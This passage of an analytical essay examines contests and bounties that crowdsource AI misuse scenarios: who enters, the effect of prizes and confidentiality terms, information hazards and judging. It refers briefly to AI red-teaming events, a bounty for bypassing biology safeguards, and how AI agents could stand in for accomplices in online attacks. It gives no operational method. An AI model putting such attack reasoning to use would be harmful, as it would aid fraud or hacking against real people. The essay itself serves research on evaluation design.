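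The method works best for physical devices that a team can build in a few months and test safely. It is less suited to threats such as a financial crisis, which nobody can prototype. DARPA's aims may have further narrowed the range of ideas by favouring those that would also make useful American weapons. The programme's web page, *Improv*, lists new US capabilities based on the examples among its goals, as well as countermeasures.

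The same page marks the programme as complete and gives no results. DARPA appears never to have published how many ideas it received, which ones it funded or how the prototypes performed. The successor, DARPA's *Improv 2*, was to study small systems made from commercial parts and open-source software. Its page also marks it as complete and gives no results. CBRNE Central reports that Two Six Labs won a $1,486,535 contract for it. The second round suggests that DARPA found the first one useful. But DARPA asked hobbyists in order to find ideas that the usual experts would miss, and outsiders can't tell whether it got any.

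### The case against planning around specific plots

Schneier uses "movie-plot threat" for a fear based on a very specific attack scenario. Such threats are good for scaring people, Schneier (2006), in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, argues, but it is "just silly to build national security policy around them". Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. There are far more possible plots than anyone could defend against, and people can invent new ones for nothing.
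2. A defence against one plot does little to stop the others, because attackers can switch.
3. Some measures help whatever the plot is. Investigators can catch people while they are still planning, and emergency services can limit the damage.
4. Money is limited, so most of it should go to investigation, intelligence and response.

In his 2006 essay, Schneier doesn't state the last step, though he does credit intelligence and investigation with making attacks harder. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to a congressional committee, comes close to stating it. The witness said that imagination matters, but so do judgement, street patrols and the proper allocation of resources.

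Suppose there are 1,000 equally attractive plots and a government can block 50. The government would stop 5% of attacks if attackers chose at random, and none if they knew which plots were blocked. Investigators who caught one group in five would stop more attacks in either case.

The weak point is the assumption that the options are "equally attractive". If most attackers copy a few methods that have worked before, blocking those methods could stop most attacks, at least until the attackers adapt. A contest that rewards unusual ideas measures only how many plots people can imagine, which matters less than how many anyone attempts.

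Schneier (2009) argues in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* that imagining more attacks makes people overestimate the danger. He relies on indirect evidence from four experiments in which Magne Jørgensen found that more risk analysis could make software engineers *more* optimistic about their projects. Schneier says the same mental biases have the reverse effect with terrorism, where people feel less in control and the last ideas they come up with are the most outlandish. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Jørgensen's experiments didn't test it.

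The best reply to Schneier is that a scenario can be useful even if it never happens, because it tests defences against many plots. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise about an attack by air on Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and there was no procedure for asking. That gap would have mattered in almost any attack by air. The exercise ended without a clear solution, so finding the gap did not get it fixed. The 9/11 Commission argues that a serious study of one suicide hijacking scenario, layer by layer, could have led to changes in passenger screening, cockpit doors and crew training.

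The Commission also gives a reason to doubt that investigation can replace scenarios, which is that investigators need to know what to look for. In August 2001 the FBI arrested a man whose behaviour at a flight school had seemed suspicious. The news reached the head of the CIA but had no effect on warnings of an attack. The Commission says this was because nobody had worked out what signs would precede an attack with aircraft.

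Schneier rejects this reading of 2001. He blames poor coordination within the FBI and some luck on the attackers' side, and hindsight certainly makes the right scenario easier to pick out. But he accepts that brainstorming about attacks can lead to new insights, and objects to relying on it too much. The two views therefore differ less than the word "silly" suggests. On either view, a few scenarios that each test different defences would be useful. An organiser who wanted those would choose entries for the weaknesses they expose, and might pass over the most frightening ones.

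AI weakens the premise that execution is hard, though much more for some attacks than for others. Schneier's attackers needed recruits, coordination and money to buy skills. For fraud, hacking or propaganda, an AI agent can do some of the work that used to require accomplices. Suppose that 10,000 people would like to carry out a certain online attack and one in 1,000 of them is able to, which makes ten capable attackers. If AI raised the share to one in 50, there would be 200, without anyone having had a new idea. (These numbers are invented too.)

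Physical attacks still require someone to obtain and handle materials, and a model's advice helps less with that. In RAND's 2024 exercise on biological attacks, a language model was little help, but models have improved a great deal since.

Schneier's main evidence that attacks are difficult was that years had passed without one. That record is a poor guide to online misuse now, because attackers could not yet hand work to an AI system. The third premise is also weaker, because investigators often catch groups through their messages or through a member who talks, and one person working with an AI agent has no accomplices who could reveal the plan.

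## Who enters these contests, and who stays away?

OpenAI gave no figures on the jobs, ages or countries of entrants to its Preparedness Challenge, so any account of who took part relies on inference from other programmes. Bug bounties have the best records, because many publish the names of the people they reward.

### Who hunts for bugs

Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, identified 2,504 people from the public honour rolls of 82 programmes. About 60% of them had earned only one reward. The most active fifth earned 64% of all rewards, so an organiser who dealt only with that group would have missed more than a third of the finds.

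Most active hunters worked across many programmes, while a smaller group stuck to a few products, chiefly the Chromium and Firefox web browsers. Hata and colleagues surveyed seven of these hunters. The specialists said they used the products and typically spent days on a bug, whereas the generalists said they spent a few hours and mostly wanted the money. Seven replies can't establish much, but the difference is believable.

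*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports that of the 159 bug hunters in its main survey, 147 were men, two were women, and 124 were under 30. More lived in South Asia (64) than in Europe and North America together (45), and about a third had not studied beyond secondary school. A company that invited experts would get a far more credentialed group. A group like the one surveyed probably includes few people who have run a hospital pharmacy or spent twenty years investigating insurance fraud.

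The hunters valued money and the chance to learn most, and put reputation near the bottom. Their worst complaint was managers who replied slowly or not at all, followed closely by disappointing decisions, such as a downgraded severity rating. Akgul and colleagues gave each complaint a worth, π, chosen so that the probability of a hunter rating complaint *j* above complaint *k* is

π<sub>*j*</sub> / (π<sub>*j*</sub> + π<sub>*k*</sub>)

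Poor responsiveness had a worth of 0.130, compared with 0.041 for restrictive rules on publishing, including non-disclosure agreements. A hunter would therefore rate poor responsiveness as the bigger problem about 76% of the time.

Confidentiality terms may deter more people than these responses suggest, because Akgul and colleagues found most of the respondents by writing to hunters who already had a published bug report. Anyone who had read the terms and walked away was not on the list, a survivor bias that they acknowledge. Such people might share some of the concerns raised in the interviews. Six of the 24 interviewees would not consider a programme without a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow the rules. Two said they might keep a potential bug to themselves to avoid an argument over whether it was in scope.

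Public red-teaming events can draw a bigger crowd. The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attracted 2,244 people in August 2023, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. One of the organisers had flown in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the participants. Most of the others were presumably at the convention anyway, and the head count doesn't show what expertise any of the participants had.

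Entrants had to do more at the following year's event. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes a move from tricking several models with one-off prompts to reporting flaws in a single model, using a testing framework called Inspect. Such reports are more useful to organisers, but the extra procedure probably put off some people who would have been comfortable using a chat window.

### Why new people matter

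In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with bug hunters. They found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. This gives organisers a reason to look for new contributors instead of trying to get more out of their best ones.

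Their model starts with a researcher who is certain to find one bug. The chance of reaching each further bug is a fixed fraction β of the chance of reaching the one before:

*P*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = β · *P*<sub>*k*</sub>, with β < 1

If β were 0.5 (an invented value), the researcher would have a 50% chance of reaching a second bug, 25% of reaching a third and about 0.2% of reaching a tenth. The real decline was gentler but still steep. The frequency of a researcher's *k*th find in a programme fell as *k*<sup>−1.85</sup>, so tenth finds were about 1.4% as common as first ones.

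Rewards rose as researchers found more bugs, but not fast enough to offset the falling probability of finding them. Maillart and colleagues multiply the cumulative reward, which grew as *k*<sup>1.40</sup>, by this probability. The resulting expected payoff shrinks as *k*<sup>−0.45</sup>, falling to about 35% of its starting value by the tenth bug. For a researcher who moves between programmes, the same calculation gives *k*<sup>0.19</sup>, or about one and a half times the starting value by the tenth bug. Researchers therefore do better by moving on, and they do move. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about one fewer report that month at each existing programme.

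Finds also surged at first, then declined roughly as 1/*t*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, the tenth week brings about 40% as many finds as the first, and the fiftieth about 21%.

Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that each researcher brings a particular mix of skills and habits of mind, which exposes certain bugs and is then used up. They advise organisers to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping past winners. In their data, twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs (the number of bugs grew as *h*<sup>1.10</sup>, where *h* is the number of researchers).

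That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data are records of rewards and so seem to leave out researchers who found nothing. A programme full of easy bugs would also attract more people. The size of the bound is uncertain too, since Maillart and colleagues give it as about 40 bounties in their text and about 400 in a caption.

It is a reasonable guess that people run out of misuse scenarios in the same way, because most people's ideas about crime come from their job, their reading and a few things that happened to them or their friends.

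Maillart and colleagues also criticise Uber for using its bug bounty to recruit, because researchers who don't expect a job offer may lose interest, though they didn't test this. If they are right, OpenAI's promise to look for recruits among the top contenders could have discouraged people with established careers in other fields, who are the most likely to know about those fields.

### Do outsiders find different things?

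*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares reports from staff and outside bug hunters on Firefox and on Chromium, which supplies most of the code for Google Chrome. Outsiders submitted 12,221 of the 25,358 valid reports on Chromium and 1,837 of the 6,066 on Firefox. The flaws they reported differed from those found by staff in type, severity and the part of the browser affected. On Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in general use, compared with 50% of staff reports.

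Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement a company's own team. The two groups may find different problems partly because staff have to test unfinished versions of the browser while outsiders tend to examine the released one, and not only because outsiders bring fresh ideas. The reason hardly matters to an organiser, as long as the findings differ.

There is also evidence that outsiders sometimes do better than specialists at the specialists' own problems. InnoCentive is a website where companies post scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories have tried and failed to solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, posted to a network that grew to 80,000 people. The companies judged 49 solved. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1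 to 7, how far the problem lay outside their own field. The odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each point further from the field.

They argue that newcomers are free of the field's assumptions and bring different methods. But 72.5% of winners said they had based their submission at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. An outsider may often contribute by knowing that people in another field have already faced the problem. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a pharmacist or a shipping clerk will spot a misuse that AI researchers have missed.

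There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The 3.3% is significant only at the 10% level, and it comes from 320 survey responses, 39 of them from winners. These outsiders were also highly trained, with 65% holding a PhD. The companies mostly posted problems that their own staff had already failed to solve, so the sample mostly left out the problems insiders are best at solving. A laboratory can also test whether a proposed solution works, whereas in a scenario contest, a plan may look original because its author doesn't know why it would fail.

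In the InnoCentive data, women were also less likely than men to submit a solution after opening a problem. They made up 15.6% of those who opened one but 11.4% of those who submitted. Women who submitted won slightly more often than men, 9 out of 113 against 50 out of 880. Jeppesen and Lakhani estimate a larger advantage after adjusting for who chose to enter, and attribute it to women's exclusion from the core of the scientific establishment. The raw gap is only two or three extra winners, so it could easily be luck. There is no sign that the women who stayed away would have done worse.

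### What members of the public write

The closest thing to a scenario contest whose entrants are known is a set of studies in which researchers pay members of the public to write short stories about harm from AI. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) makes the usual argument for asking them, that lay people have situational knowledge that expert assessments miss.

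Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked EU residents to imagine how generative AI could damage the news within five years. They offered a small bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged on how creative, specific, believable and plausible they were. They kept 119 stories after discarding those that were off topic or looked machine-written.

| Group | Stories | What stood out |
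|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Harm to people's well-being; loss of trust in the news |
| Content creators | 41 | Declining quality of journalism |
| Technology developers | 43 | The few stories about security came mainly from this group |

All three groups wrote often about fake news, lost jobs and polarisation. The differences between them were partly due to the instructions, so they don't prove that each occupation sees its own dangers. Each group had to choose a main character of its own kind, so journalists and copywriters wrote about people who make content. The sample was also narrower than its spread of countries suggests, since about 89% of the writers were white and most had a degree.

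*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) reports a similar exercise with 106 people in the United States, who could write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots. Nearly half set their stories in everyday private life. Only a few described deliberate misuse, such as cheating in exams or spreading misinformation, and two were set in politics. About 59% of white participants' stories included a bad effect, compared with 44% of other participants'. The researchers tested 18 associations and found only this one significant, and chance alone would produce about one. They call the analysis underpowered and exploratory.

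Across these two studies, political manipulation was common in the stories when the topic was news and rare when the topic was chatbots. If the same holds for contests, the 70% figure for persuasion entries in OpenAI's contest may reflect what OpenAI asked more than who entered.

Members of the public also share some blind spots, so asking more of them will still leave some threats unnoticed. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Most knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but respondents were often unaware of failures that begin with the developer's decisions, such as how it collects data. The survey covered many kinds of failure, not just misuse, but people probably find it hard to write a scenario about any part of a system they never see.

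### Who is probably missing

Nobody has counted the people who stay away from scenario contests, so the table is an inference from what each group knows and could lose.

| People | What they might know | Why they might not enter |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigators | Which schemes criminals repeat and which they abandon | Employers restrict what they may say about cases |
| Victims | How an attack looks to the person on the receiving end | Embarrassment, a pending court case, or no wish to write as the attacker |
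| Officials with security clearance | What hostile groups have already tried | Secrecy laws |
| Biosecurity specialists | Which obstacles really stop an attack | Professional caution about putting such things in writing |
| People the terms rule out | How things work in their own country or industry | Rules on age, residence or employer, or an agreement they can't sign |
| Offenders | What pays and what isn't worth the trouble | Entering could expose them and ruin a method they use |

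Many of these people would also never hear about the contest, because a company that announces a call on its own website mostly reaches people who already follow it.

A contest's terms can shut people out even when the organiser has good reasons for them. For example, an academic who needs to publish might reasonably decline the non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's private biology programme. The size of the prize also affects who enters, since an amount that excites a student may not interest a senior specialist.

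Offenders are the hardest group to replace, because everyone else has to imagine them. When Kieslich and colleagues tested their task, people had trouble imagining characters unlike anyone they knew, so the researchers let each group write about someone like themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, asked its entrants to imagine being a malicious actor.

The browser data give some idea of how far off law-abiding people's guesses about attacks can be. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used. In Chromium, 71% of the exploited flaws were high severity, compared with 45% of those that outside hunters reported. Hunters rarely reported flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. The samples are small and exclude undetected attacks. Still, these hunters could examine the same software as the attackers, while someone writing about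 fraud without direct experience of it has much less information.

Choosing experts by hand solves only part of the problem, because many of them can still come from similar workplaces and regions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 people with experience of AI risk. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities, 12 people worked in government and nine worked at the companies building the most advanced AI. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two people were in Africa.

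Some invented numbers show how much absence can cost. Suppose one person in 1,000 knows about a particular threat. If 500 people chosen at random enter a contest, the chance that at least one of them knows about it is

1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 39%

Now suppose that people who know about the threat are ten times less likely to enter than everyone else. They make up about one in 10,000 of the entrants, and the chance falls to

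1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 5%

The organiser would need about 5,000 entrants to get back to a 39% chance by publicity alone. Recruiting ten entrants from an occupation in which one in 20 people knows about the threat would give it a 40% chance. But the organiser has to guess the right occupation, and it is running an open call partly because it doesn't know whom to ask.

### Why informed people may keep quiet

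People who know about a threat and enter the contest may still not write the threat down, because a description could help an attacker. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) discusses this problem. Sometimes the danger is in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, but the idea alone can be enough if a capable person can work out the rest. Publicity can make even a well-known idea more dangerous, because an attacker has many methods to choose from and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.

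Scenario contests give entrants credit for picking out a promising method, explaining it clearly and showing that it would work, which are the same things that make information hazardous. Someone who understands the subject can see when a description would help an attacker, and so has more reason to hold back than a novice, who can comfortably submit a frightening plan that would never work. If many people behave this way, the entries will be less well informed than the people who considered entering.

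The only direct evidence of self-censorship comes from readers who told Schneier that their ideas were too terrifying to post. It shows that some people censor themselves, but not that the best-informed people do. Nobody can check whether the withheld plots were any good, and people may overrate the danger of their own ideas.

Self-censorship matters most for ideas that few people have. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a threat has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that at least one person submits it is 99% if 20 potential entrants know about it, but only 20% if one does. The organiser will hear about widely known threats anyway, but will miss many of the little-known ones it hoped to find.

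That may not be as bad as it sounds, because an idea that occurred to only one careful specialist may not have occurred to any criminal either. In the browser data, only about 9% of the flaws in versions already in general use had a second, independent discoverer. The rate was low partly because engineers fixed many flaws before anyone else had time to find them, so it is a poor guide to how long a secret would last if nobody acted on it. Criminals also have more reason than most people to look for such ideas.

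People are probably more willing to submit scenarios privately, as in OpenAI's contest, than to post them on a public blog like Schneier's. But OpenAI had promised to publish novel ideas and entries, so a cautious biologist might have preferred to call a colleague in government.

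## What do prizes attract?

An organiser can change how much it pays people, though not what they know. The best evidence on what bigger rewards attract comes from Google's main bug bounty, where rewards had barely changed since 2013. In July 2024 Google raised the highest ones by about 200%. The maximum for a single flaw rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for flaws in its least important products stayed roughly the same.

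### Google's pay rise

Wang and colleagues examined 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported to the programme between January 2023 and December 2024. The monthly average was 35.4 bugs before the change and 48.3 after, a rise of 37%.

That isn't firm evidence that the money caused the rise. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but reports might have been increasing anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, fitting one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and looking for a jump between them. They estimated a jump of 10 extra bugs a month, with a 95% interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the data are consistent with no jump. The test could also have missed a real effect, because serious bugs can take months to find and a gradual rise doesn't look like a jump.

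Another complication is that Google opened a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with its own publicity. Cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the total, and when Wang and colleagues excluded them, the overall rise disappeared. That result is also hard to interpret, because a large grant in December drew some of the best researchers away from the rest of the programme.

The results for valuable bugs are clearer. Wang and colleagues express them as elasticities, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. For all bugs, the elasticity was 36.6% / 177%, or about 0.21, so doubling the average reward was associated with roughly 20% more bugs. An elasticity above 1 means the number of bugs grew faster than the average reward.

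| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 (products where a flaw has global impact) | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The Tier 0 interval is so wide because there were few such bugs, about six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, judging by the published percentages. Still, Tier 0 was the only one of the three high-value groups that clearly jumped in July 2024, when it rose by 2.3 bugs a month. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a result that strong about 3% of the time. Google's new price list also gave Tier 0 its own column, so some of the increase could reflect how staff sorted the bugs.

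Another weakness of the elasticities is that they use the rewards Google paid rather than the ones it advertised, so average pay depends partly on which bugs came in. Average pay rose by 76% in two comparison programmes whose advertised rewards had stayed much the same.

Multiplying the averages suggests that Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. Paying nearly four times as much for 37% more bugs would be a poor bargain if all bugs were equally valuable, so the case for higher rewards depends on the more valuable ones.

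Veterans of the programme accounted for much of the increase in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of those who joined after the pay rise were unusually productive in their first six months. Wang and colleagues suggest there are two sorts of bug hunter. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income and choose programmes that pay more. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product, and once the reward is large enough to make reporting it worthwhile, a larger one makes little difference to them.

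If that is right, a bigger prize does little to reach people like a pharmacist or insurance investigator who knows about one unusual danger. It mostly gets more work from people who already look for flaws and attracts others like them.

### More entrants, less effort each

A bug bounty pays for every valid new bug, so a hunter loses little when other people join. In a contest with a fixed number of awards, each extra entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Some economists concluded that organisers should limit research contests to a few entrants, perhaps only two, so that each has a good reason to work hard.

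Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, replied that the right size for a contest depends on what the organiser wants. A sales manager needs good results from the whole team, but a research department can accept a hundred bad ideas if it also gets an outstanding one.

Among the kinds of contest they model, the closest to a scenario contest is the "ideation project", such as a competition to design a logo. Entrants have similar ability but don't know the organiser's taste. The quality of an entry is

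*v* = *β* + *θ* ln *e* + *ξ*

where *β* is the ability that everyone shares, *e* is the entrant's effort, *θ* is how much effort improves an entry, and *ξ* is luck in matching the organiser's taste. The spread of that luck is *μ*. If there are *n* entrants and each responds sensibly to the others, everyone's effort is proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*². The luckiest of the *n* entries, meanwhile, can expect a bonus of *μ* ln *n*.

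Suppose a contest grows from 10 entrants to 500. Each person's effort falls by a factor of 45, which lowers the quality of every entry by 3.8*θ* (ln 45 ≈ 3.8). But the luckiest of 500 entries beats the luckiest of ten by 3.9*μ* (ln 50 ≈ 3.9). The winner is therefore better in the larger contest if luck (*μ*) matters at least about as much as effort (*θ*). In the model, a large contest is worth entering only when *μ* is greater than *θ*, so an organiser who cares only about the best entry should let everybody in, while one who cares about the average entry should limit who can enter.

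In the model, effort falls as *μ* rises, because hard work is less worthwhile when the judges' taste is hard to predict. In ideation projects, a single prize also draws more effort than the same money split in two. OpenAI's decision to split its prize money into ten equal awards in 2023 may still have been sensible. The model assumes that the organiser wants one excellent solution, but someone looking for unknown dangers would rather have ten different ones.

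Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested the trade-off on TopCoder, a site where programmers race to solve problems in 75 minutes. The site divided competitors into virtual rooms of up to 20, and nearly all had at least 15. The number of rivals varied partly because some people who signed up never appeared, so the variation had little to do with the problem. The data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

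Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room, typically 283, by about 4.6 points. Overall, the top score fell by only 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. On problems from a single field, which usually have a standard solution, each extra rival lowered the top score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several fields, the top score rose by about 2.2 points, though that gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

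This is mildly encouraging for large scenario contests. A good misuse scenario often combines fields too, such as how a hospital works and what a language model can do, and nobody knows in advance who will have the best one. But a room of 20 programmers is very different from a field of several hundred writers. TopCoder also scored every program with a set of tests, so it could not overlook the best solution, whereas judges who have to read 500 scenarios might.

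The logo model leaves out the problem of recognising the best entry, because the best logo is the one the organiser likes most. A threat can be serious whether or not the judges like the entry that describes it. Extra entrants raise the chance that somebody submits an important scenario, but the organiser still has to recognise it.

TopCoder's contestants competed for public ratings as well as cash. They cared a great deal about their ratings, partly because companies such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating. About a third of these contests offered cash prizes, and managers noticed little difference in performance when they did. Extra rivals lowered scores by a similar amount whether or not the contest offered a prize.

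### What an entry is worth to the entrant

The same mixture of motives affects the value of entering a scenario contest. OpenAI offered ten awards of $25,000 in API credits. If 500 people entered (an assumption), each had a 2% chance on average, and the average entry was worth

10 × $25,000 / 500 = $500

in credits. With 200 entries the figure would be $1,250, and with 900 it would be about $280.

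Bug bounty averages can look far more generous when they cover only people who were paid. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 researchers, or about $35,600 each. The comparable figure for OpenAI's contest is the $25,000 in credits that each winner received, not the $500.

An expected $500 favours quick entries. Suppose that four hours' work gives an entrant a 1% chance of an award and 40 hours gives a 4% chance. The quick entry is worth $250, or about $63 an hour. The careful one is worth $1,000, but the extra 36 hours add only $750, or about $21 an hour. Anyone who could earn more than that elsewhere has a financial reason to stop after four hours. (These chances are invented.)

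Credits are also worth much more to some people than to others, and so is the chance of a job, which OpenAI raised as a possibility for the top contenders. In the next table, three imaginary entrants each have a 2% chance of an award. The table also assumes that entering gives the graduate a 1% chance of a job worth $100,000 more to them than their next-best option.

| Entrant (all figures invented) | What $25,000 in credits is worth to them | Value of a 2% chance of credits | Value of the chance of a job | Total |
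|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who already pays for the API | $25,000 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Hospital pharmacist with little use for credits | $2,500 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Graduate who wants to work at OpenAI | $10,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

If an entry takes ten hours and each of them values an hour at $40, entering costs each person $400 in time. Entering is worth more than that to the developer and the graduate, but not to the pharmacist. A cash award of the same size would have raised the pharmacist's total to $500, enough to make entering worthwhile.

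Many people would enter for reasons this calculation leaves out, such as worry about a particular danger or enjoyment of the puzzle, and the contest did receive hundreds of entries. But to the extent that money and career matter, credits and job prospects favour people who already work with AI, and their ideas are probably the ones an AI company's staff could most easily have thought of themselves.

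### What different finds pay

People who could look for several kinds of problem also have reason to compare rewards. OpenAI's security bounty began in 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards through new bug bounty*. The maximum later rose to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. At the same time, OpenAI offered small grants, paid in API credits, for good research proposals.

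In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. By contrast, Quinn reports that the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened in March for abuse and safety problems that don't count as security flaws, started with a maximum of $7,500.

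| What the finder submits | OpenAI's highest reward | When |
|---|---|---|
| A misuse scenario | $25,000 in API credits | 2023 |
| A safety or abuse flaw | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| A way past the biology safeguards | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| A security flaw | about $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |

These are maximums, and typical rewards are much lower, but they still give a skilled hunter a reason to look for some kinds of flaws over others. If a critical security flaw pays $30,000 and a safety flaw pays $7,500, the hunter would need to be four times as likely to find the safety flaw in the same time for both searches to pay equally well on average.

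Google's figures fit the idea that people look for bugs where the rewards are relatively higher. Before July 2024, a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers earned up to $31,337 in both ordinary and highly sensitive products. Afterwards, it earned up to $75,000 in an ordinary product and $101,010 in a highly sensitive one. Ordinary products' share of all bugs fell from about 29% to 14%, even though their top reward had more than doubled. The new way of sorting bugs may also explain part of this shift.

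OpenAI's latest changes direct bug hunters more precisely. They set aside bonus money for short campaigns on newly launched features and add a five-level loyalty scheme that pays larger bonuses at higher levels. Loyalty bonuses go against Maillart and colleagues' advice to focus on newcomers. Google's experience gives the bonuses some support, since better pay redirected its veterans towards valuable bugs. But Tier 0 and high-merit finds tapered off later in 2025, and Wang and colleagues think the remaining bugs may have become harder to find.

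OpenAI may pay less for safety flaws because it faces less competition for them, rather than because it considers them unimportant. Brokers buy a narrow range of security flaws for far more than a bounty pays, but there is no obvious rival market for a three-page misuse scenario. Whatever the reason for the difference, a hunter motivated by money will spend less time on misuse.

### Paying for quality that nobody can check

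When OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems and asked people to report them on a separate form. OpenAI said these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The newer safety bounty covers some of these problems.

Higher pay could get Google better bug finds because its engineers could check that each bug was real. Some of the improvement was in the reporting, since "high merit" describes the report as well as the flaw. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports too, because a reliable demonstration shows its engineers when a bug can be exploited and helps them fix it. Paying for presentation is fairly safe in a bug bounty because engineers can't reproduce a flaw that doesn't exist, however well the report is written. Rewards also attract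 worthless reports, which somebody has to read, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, eventually removed their bounty.

In a contest judged only on written entries, an entrant can win by improving either the scenario or the writing. Suppose that an hour spent checking the facts adds one point to an entry's score, and an hour spent on the writing adds two. An entrant who wants to win will work on the writing, and a larger prize will lead them to spend more hours on it. Checking is also riskier, because the entrant may discover that the plan wouldn't work and have nothing left to submit.

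Expert judges can reduce this problem if they know enough to spot a scenario that is persuasive but technically weak. OpenAI's graders scored technical rigor, so persuasive writing alone probably wouldn't have won. A large prize might also attract a specialist who knows a great deal but writes badly. No study seems to have varied the prize in a scenario contest, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

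An organiser could rely less on the judges by paying in stages, as DARPA did with its prototypes. It could offer a modest sum for a promising scenario and a much larger one if a central step works in a safe test. The larger sum would buy something closer to what Google bought, but it would also steer entrants towards threats that are easy to test.

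## Do judges pick novel scenarios or familiar ones?

OpenAI's graders scored entries for uniqueness, and persuasion, the most common subject among the submissions, does not appear in the winning titles. Judges can evidently pass over familiar ideas when the organiser asks for new ones, but research on product ideas, grant proposals and suggestion schemes shows that they often choose the familiar ones instead.

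Those studies are a fair guide to the act of judging misuse scenarios, since grant reviewers also read untested plans. But people judging a product or a grant hope the idea will succeed, while people judging misuse scenarios are deciding how much to worry. That difference could make a strange idea more gripping or easier to dismiss.

### Studies in which novelty did well

Poetz and Schreier (2012), in *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, compared ideas for baby products from a company's professionals with ideas that users entered in a contest. Executives scored each idea for novelty, customer benefit and feasibility without knowing who had written it. Users' ideas scored significantly higher on novelty and benefit and somewhat lower on feasibility. According to Moulvi's (2013) summary, 16 of the 22 ideas that the executives found highly novel came from users.

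Low feasibility did little to hurt the users' results, because most ideas in the study were fairly feasible. Plausibility plays a similar part in a scenario contest, where many more entries may be implausible. The executives were also only scoring ideas, which is easier than investing in them. Rotterdam School of Management reports that when the Japanese retailer Muji did invest, new products based on users' ideas had brought in about five times as much revenue after three years, on average, as those from designers. Muji had already chosen which ideas to make, though, so its selection may explain the difference as much as the source of the ideas does.

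Judges seemed to favor novelty even more in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), where specialists in language technology reviewed research ideas on paper. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.725 with their novelty scores and 0.097 with their feasibility scores, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in overall scores that each could explain alone, about 53% for novelty and 1% for feasibility. However, the same reviewers gave both scores, so someone who liked an idea may have rated its novelty generously too.

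### Studies in which it did badly

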